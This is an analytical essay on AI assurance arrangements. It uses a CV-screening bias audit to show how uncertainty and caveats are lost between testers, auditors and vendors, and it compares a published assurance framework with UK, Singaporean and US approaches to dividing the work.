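A laboratory runs the vendor's screening tool on CVs from 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 40/50, or 0.80.

The laboratory also works out how much chance could have affected this ratio. For each group, it divides the share of applicants the tool rejected by the number it selected. It then adds the two results and takes the square root to get the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, which is √(0.5/50 + 0.6/40), or about 0.158. This gives a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 0.59 to 1.09. The results are consistent with a tool that treats men and women alike, and also with one that selects about six women for every ten men.

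| Who | What they write or see | What drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | "The tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 1.09. We tested version 3 on graduate applications in April." | Most of what the testers know about the CVs and where they came from |
| Auditor | "On graduate applications in April, version 3's impact ratio for women met the 0.80 threshold." | The interval and the number of CVs |
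| Vendor | "Independently audited for bias" | The result, the threshold, the groups compared, the type of application, the version and the date |
| Applicant | A badge | What the audit was about |

All of these statements are true, but an applicant who sees the badge knows almost nothing about how the tool treats people like them.

The auditor's step does the most damage because the auditor's sentence sounds like a fact about the tool, though it only describes the result for 200 CVs. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed. A tool that selects 50% of men and 35% of women has a true ratio of 0.70, but it will still reach 0.80 in about one in five tests of this size. Narrowing the interval to 0.75–0.85 would take about 2,500 CVs from each group.

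If the auditor had used a stricter criterion, such as requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 0.80, even a tool that selected exactly 50 men and 50 women would have failed, because the lower end would have been 0.76. An equal result would pass only with about 155 or more CVs from each group. A tester would have seen this problem immediately, so whoever sets the threshold should talk to the tester before the test. In a split arrangement, the threshold may already be in the auditor's contract when the laboratory starts work.

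The vendor's phrase, "independently audited for bias," is worse in a different way, because it would have been just as true if the tool had failed. An employer who reads it will naturally assume the tool passed, and an applicant over 55 who sees the badge may assume someone checked for age bias.

### What a direct engagement would change

In a direct engagement, the auditor would have counted the 50 men and 40 women and calculated the interval. An auditor who knows the interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09 would find it harder to write "met the threshold" without qualification. The employer would also know who was responsible if the conclusion proved misleading.

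Still, the auditor might leave the interval out to keep the report short or the client happy. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 should arguably mention it in either kind of engagement, because the standard requires reports to describe significant limits on the measurement. The direct engagement also lacks the second check, so if the auditor's staff had counted withdrawn applications as rejections, no separate firm could catch the mistake.

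The last two steps would not change, because the vendor would still write the brochure and design the badge. New York's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios, but an applicant still has to find the page and interpret the numbers.

Contracts could help here, whoever does the measuring. The laboratory could insist on approving the auditor's summaries of its figures. The auditor could let the vendor mention the audit only next to a sentence that the auditor had written, such as "In a small test, this tool selected 40 women for every 50 men, and the true gap could be much larger or zero." That sentence is short enough to print beside a badge. Some vendors would look for an auditor who didn't impose this condition, so it would work better as a rule for the whole profession than as one firm's policy.

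### One assessor from the interviews to the final grade

Kim and colleagues designed their assurance framework so that one assessor gathers the evidence, judges it and writes the report. The framework shows what an assessor can find this way and how difficult the approach is to carry out in full.

The assessor begins by identifying the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role should be at each stage, from deciding to build the system to monitoring it in use. The assessor then interviews these people using prepared questions and collects the data, code, models and documents.

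The assessor next completes the maturity matrix, which covers 41 topics. Each topic gets two grades, one for the process the team followed and one for the outcome. The possible grades are "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" and "industry-leading". One topic, for example, is whether the system suits the organisation's work. The process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if that existing way of working is better in every relevant respect.

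The report gives the whole system one of four ratings, based on its weakest grades. A single "lagging" grade limits the system to the second-lowest rating. For the highest rating, all 82 grades must be at least "intermediate". If each grade independently had a 95% chance of being that good, fewer than 2% of systems would get the highest rating, so the overall rating may not help much in telling good systems apart. A buyer would learn far more from the grades for individual topics, which the report also shows.

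Kim and colleagues' lowest rating means that the assessor did not have enough access to carry out the evaluation, and it applies if the assessor can't grade even one topic. This is a good rule. When X did not give FTI its assessment of data-related risks, the gap affected only a few of FTI's dozens of conclusions. Under this rule, the same gap would have led to the lowest overall rating.

The two trials support the argument that an assessor should learn the context as well as test outputs. At the private company with the document-tagging tool, a manager said the project came from the "aggressiveness of [the] business to show that they're doing something" in AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. The developers had not adequately consulted the people who would use the tool. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for",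 and the company never deployed it. A laboratory that received only the finished model and a set of documents could have measured the model's accuracy without discovering these problems.

A staff member at the public agency who used the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Three development teams had worked on the tool in turn, and the staff member found it hard to recall the early work. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable early, before people leave and mistakes become expensive. This is also a reason to have one assessor throughout, since a tester who arrives at the end depends on whatever the earlier teams wrote down.

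However, these trials were in effect a test of the interviews, and they prove very little about the framework as a whole. Kim and colleagues used the interviews about the first tool to help design the maturity matrix and then applied it to the same tool, so it is unsurprising that the matrix picked up the tool's problems. They interviewed 11 people across the two organisations but nobody from the affected communities. They also did not collect the data, performance figures or documents that the assessor needs to grade outcomes. On a strict reading of their own rules, both tools should have received the lowest rating, for inadequate access.

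The six experts gave their opinions after a presentation of about ten minutes, without using the framework. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and referrals. Most of the experts thought the framework was sound and easy to learn, but three expected assessors to make errors, partly because of differences in skill and judgement. One said the framework was less suited to general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business better. PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance, sponsors the research centre that provided some of the funding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and say that properly testing the framework's effectiveness would require a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

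The framework also shows a risk of giving the assessor too many roles. The assessor's report recommends improvements, and on the next visit the assessor checks whether the organisation has made them. Two of the experts wanted this to be an ongoing partnership. After a few rounds, the assessor would be grading the results of their own advice, and might be slow to admit that the advice was bad. A second assessor could regrade a few topics each year without repeating all the interviews, which would restore some of the independent check with modest extra work.

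### How the UK divides the work

Britain has given different parts of AI assurance to different institutions. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, describes the plan. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads on building a profession. NPL and the AI Security Institute lead on measurement, and techUK represents the companies that build, buy and check AI systems. UKAS continues to accredit certifiers.

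The measurement part has the clearest budget. According to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, NPL will receive £10.5 million before tax to run the centre from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded NPL the contract without a competition. The centre will support the development of new testing tools and research good ways to evaluate AI, focusing on highly capable systems. It will also help companies check that their assurance products work, and share knowledge across the sector. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which the government had announced as an £11 million programme.

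The centre's budget comes to about £2.6 million a year, in a market that the UK government valued at £1.01 billion in 2024. That may be enough, because every firm in the market can use a good test method. The government cited a World Privacy Forum report which found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, so the centre has plenty to check. But its focus on highly capable systems may leave less time for ordinary uses such as CV screening.

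UKAS has moved beyond the pilot stage of accreditation. In January 2026, it accredited BSI, Britain's national standards body, to certify AI. BMTA, an association for measurement and testing organisations, called this the world's first such accreditation. BSI also sells a service that audits algorithms and tests datasets, and it belongs to the consortium that is designing the profession. These roles may all be compatible, but they make the British division of work less clear than its formal structure would suggest.

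The division also applies to the supporting institutions rather than to each assessment. NPL will help to develop tests but will not measure every screening tool, and UKAS checks certifiers rather than tools. A single British assurance firm can still measure a tool, judge the result and write the report. In the example of the 200 CVs, the new institutions might have given the laboratory a better test and the employer a more competent auditor, but they would not have stopped the vendor from reducing the result to four words.

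### Why the government chose to build a profession

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of assurance. It could certify or register the individuals who do the work (professionalisation), certify the processes they use, or accredit the firms that employ them. It left out certification of AI products, although most people would probably take a badge on a screening tool to mean that the product itself was certified.

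Certifying processes would have addressed consistency most directly. A firm could show, for example, that its bias audits followed a recognised standard, so customers would know what to expect. But assurance firms often combine several techniques to suit a client, so a certificate for one technique might cover only a small part of the job. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government pointed to a scheme for cyber security products where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost kept many firms out.

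The government's best objection was that certification could suggest that experts agree on how to assure AI systems when they still disagree. For instance, an official mark on a four-fifths test might persuade employers that four fifths is the right threshold, though experts haven't settled on one. A firm with a certified process would also find it harder to change that process as methods improved.

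Accrediting assurance firms raised a similar problem. UKAS needs requirements to assess a firm against, but the firms offer such varied services that few requirements would fit them all. The government thought the most practical form of accreditation for now was accredited certification of a firm's management system. That might show that a firm keeps good records and handles complaints, but not that it can design a bias test.

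Professionalisation avoids some of these difficulties because a competent person can adapt when methods change. Kim and colleagues' trials partly support this, since their interviewers needed to rephrase questions for people without technical backgrounds and adjust definitions to each organisation. The government could also copy the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets standards for cyber security professionals. BCS had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered.

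The weakness of this choice is that a qualified person can still use a poor test. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the required degrees. The government acknowledged that a profession needs training and qualifications that mostly don't exist yet, and thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It proposed starting with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature. This order seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats registration as a substitute for NPL's work on measurement or for rules on who pays.

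### What the consortium has produced

The consortium meant to build this profession began work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. Its members include UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute. BCS says the consortium will initially run for one year.

BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver that year: a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registration, and requirements for the information assessors need from their clients. The consortium will also make recommendations on data standards, compatibility with other countries, and how the profession should grow.

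The work on what information to share matters most when different people gather the evidence and report on it. Clients sometimes refuse to share what an assessor needs, and sometimes risk sharing far more than necessary. A standard list for a bias audit could require the laboratory to give the auditor its interval, sample sizes and source of CVs along with the ratio. The auditor could then write a better sentence, even if nothing forced them to use the extra information.

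In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code, the skills framework and the information work as underway, and noted that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, which techUK published at the end of November, Buckley (2026) describes the consortium as driving work on the profession but says that the country still needs to connect the separate efforts. So far, then, the consortium has produced a plan and a membership list. That is not a serious failing after six months, but neither helps an employer who is choosing a screening tool today.

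The consortium also lost its sponsoring department about six weeks after it started. In July 2026, the government announced that it would break up DSIT and share out its work. The fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, gives AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, but does not mention AI assurance. In September, techUK still described the consortium as supported by DSIT. The reorganisation may make little practical difference, since BCS runs the consortium and NPL has a four-year contract. But a voluntary code has more influence when a government department requires its suppliers to follow it, and it is unclear which department would now do that.

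Buckley's paper deals with energy, water, transport and similar services. Most of these organisations buy AI rather than build it, so the purchase is a good moment to demand evidence, and the same applies to buyers in other sectors. Buckley wants evidence that vendors can reuse for several buyers. This would save money by avoiding repeated work, but later buyers would rely more on the written report because they would have had no contact with the people who ran the tests. For example, a vendor could easily use a ratio from one employer's graduate applicants in a sale to a hospital.

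### Pairing and licensing

Singapore tried a different way to divide the work in February 2025, when its AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot paired organisations deploying generative AI with specialist assurance providers. According to the UK government, it aimed to help establish common practices for testing generative AI applications.

Pairing a deployer with a specialist has an advantage over a long chain because the deployer knows what the system is for and what a bad failure would look like, and the specialist knows how to test for it. If a hospital worked with a tester, for example, the hospital could explain that leaving an allergy out of a summary is far worse than writing a clumsy sentence, and the tester could weight the errors accordingly. The tester could then explain the uncertainty to the people deciding whether to use the system.

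Pairing does less for outsiders. A patient has no part in the conversation between the hospital and the tester, and the hospital would normally decide how much to tell the patient. Close cooperation is also a poor basis for an independent opinion, for the same reason as the ongoing partnership that Kim and colleagues' experts wanted. Pairing therefore seems better suited to working out how to test new kinds of systems than to reassuring outsiders.

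Some Americans propose to combine the tasks instead, in private bodies called independent verification organisations. In the usual version, a state sets broad goals, such as preventing certain harms, and licenses these bodies to check whether AI developers meet those goals. Each body sets its own detailed criteria and tests, and a developer that passes gets some protection if someone later sues it. A study of the idea in Virginia was due in November 2026.

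Supporters want private experts to update the tests faster than a legislature could. The licence also gives the state some power, because the state can exclude a body that passes dangerous systems. One organisation would understand the threshold, the test and the result, so the auditor's mistake with the 200 CVs would be less likely.

But a developer could then choose a verifier for its looser criteria as well as for its lenient judgment. If one verifier required the lower end of the interval to reach 0.80 and another accepted the plain ratio, the screening tool's vendor would choose the second, though both verifiers might be honest. To prevent this, the state would have to set common minimum criteria, which it had hoped to leave to the verifiers, or retest some of the systems they had passed.

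Legal protection also makes mistakes more harmful. A misleading badge might give an applicant false confidence, but a mistaken verification could make it harder for an applicant the tool treated unfairly to win a case. A state that offers such protection should at least limit it to the harms the verifier tested for and the version it examined. Otherwise a vendor could use a test for sex bias to defend itself against a claim of age bias.

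### Who does what

| Arrangement | Who sets the criteria | Who measures | Who concludes | Who tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split chain for the screening tool | The vendor and the auditor | A laboratory | The auditor | The vendor |
| Direct engagement | Usually the auditor and the client | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor's report, for those who receive it, and the vendor for everyone else |
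| The UK's plan | Standards bodies, or the parties to each engagement | Assurance firms, with methods from NPL's centre | Assurance professionals, and certifiers that UKAS accredits | No institution has this job |
| Kim and colleagues' framework | The researchers who wrote the maturity matrix | One assessor | The same assessor | The assessor tells the organisation, which can decide whether to publish |
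| Singapore's pairing | Probably the deployer and the tester together | The tester | The tester, for the deployer | The deployer |
| Independent verification organisations | The state sets goals and the verifier fills in the details | The verifier | The verifier | The verifier or the developer |

Whether the same people or different people gather the evidence and report on it, the person affected usually gets the final account from a company with something to sell. It can be sensible for different people to do the measuring and the judging if the auditor gets the full results and can question the tester. Where an assessment depends on interviews and knowledge of an organisation's history, as in Kim and colleagues' trials, splitting the work would probably lose more than a second check would gain.

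In Britain, none of the consortium's five areas of work specifically covers what a buyer or an applicant will read, but the consortium could fit this into its existing tasks fairly easily. The skills framework could require auditors to show that a recruiter understood their conclusion. The code of ethics could require auditors to publicly correct a client who described an audit misleadingly, as accountants might if a company misquoted their opinion on its accounts.
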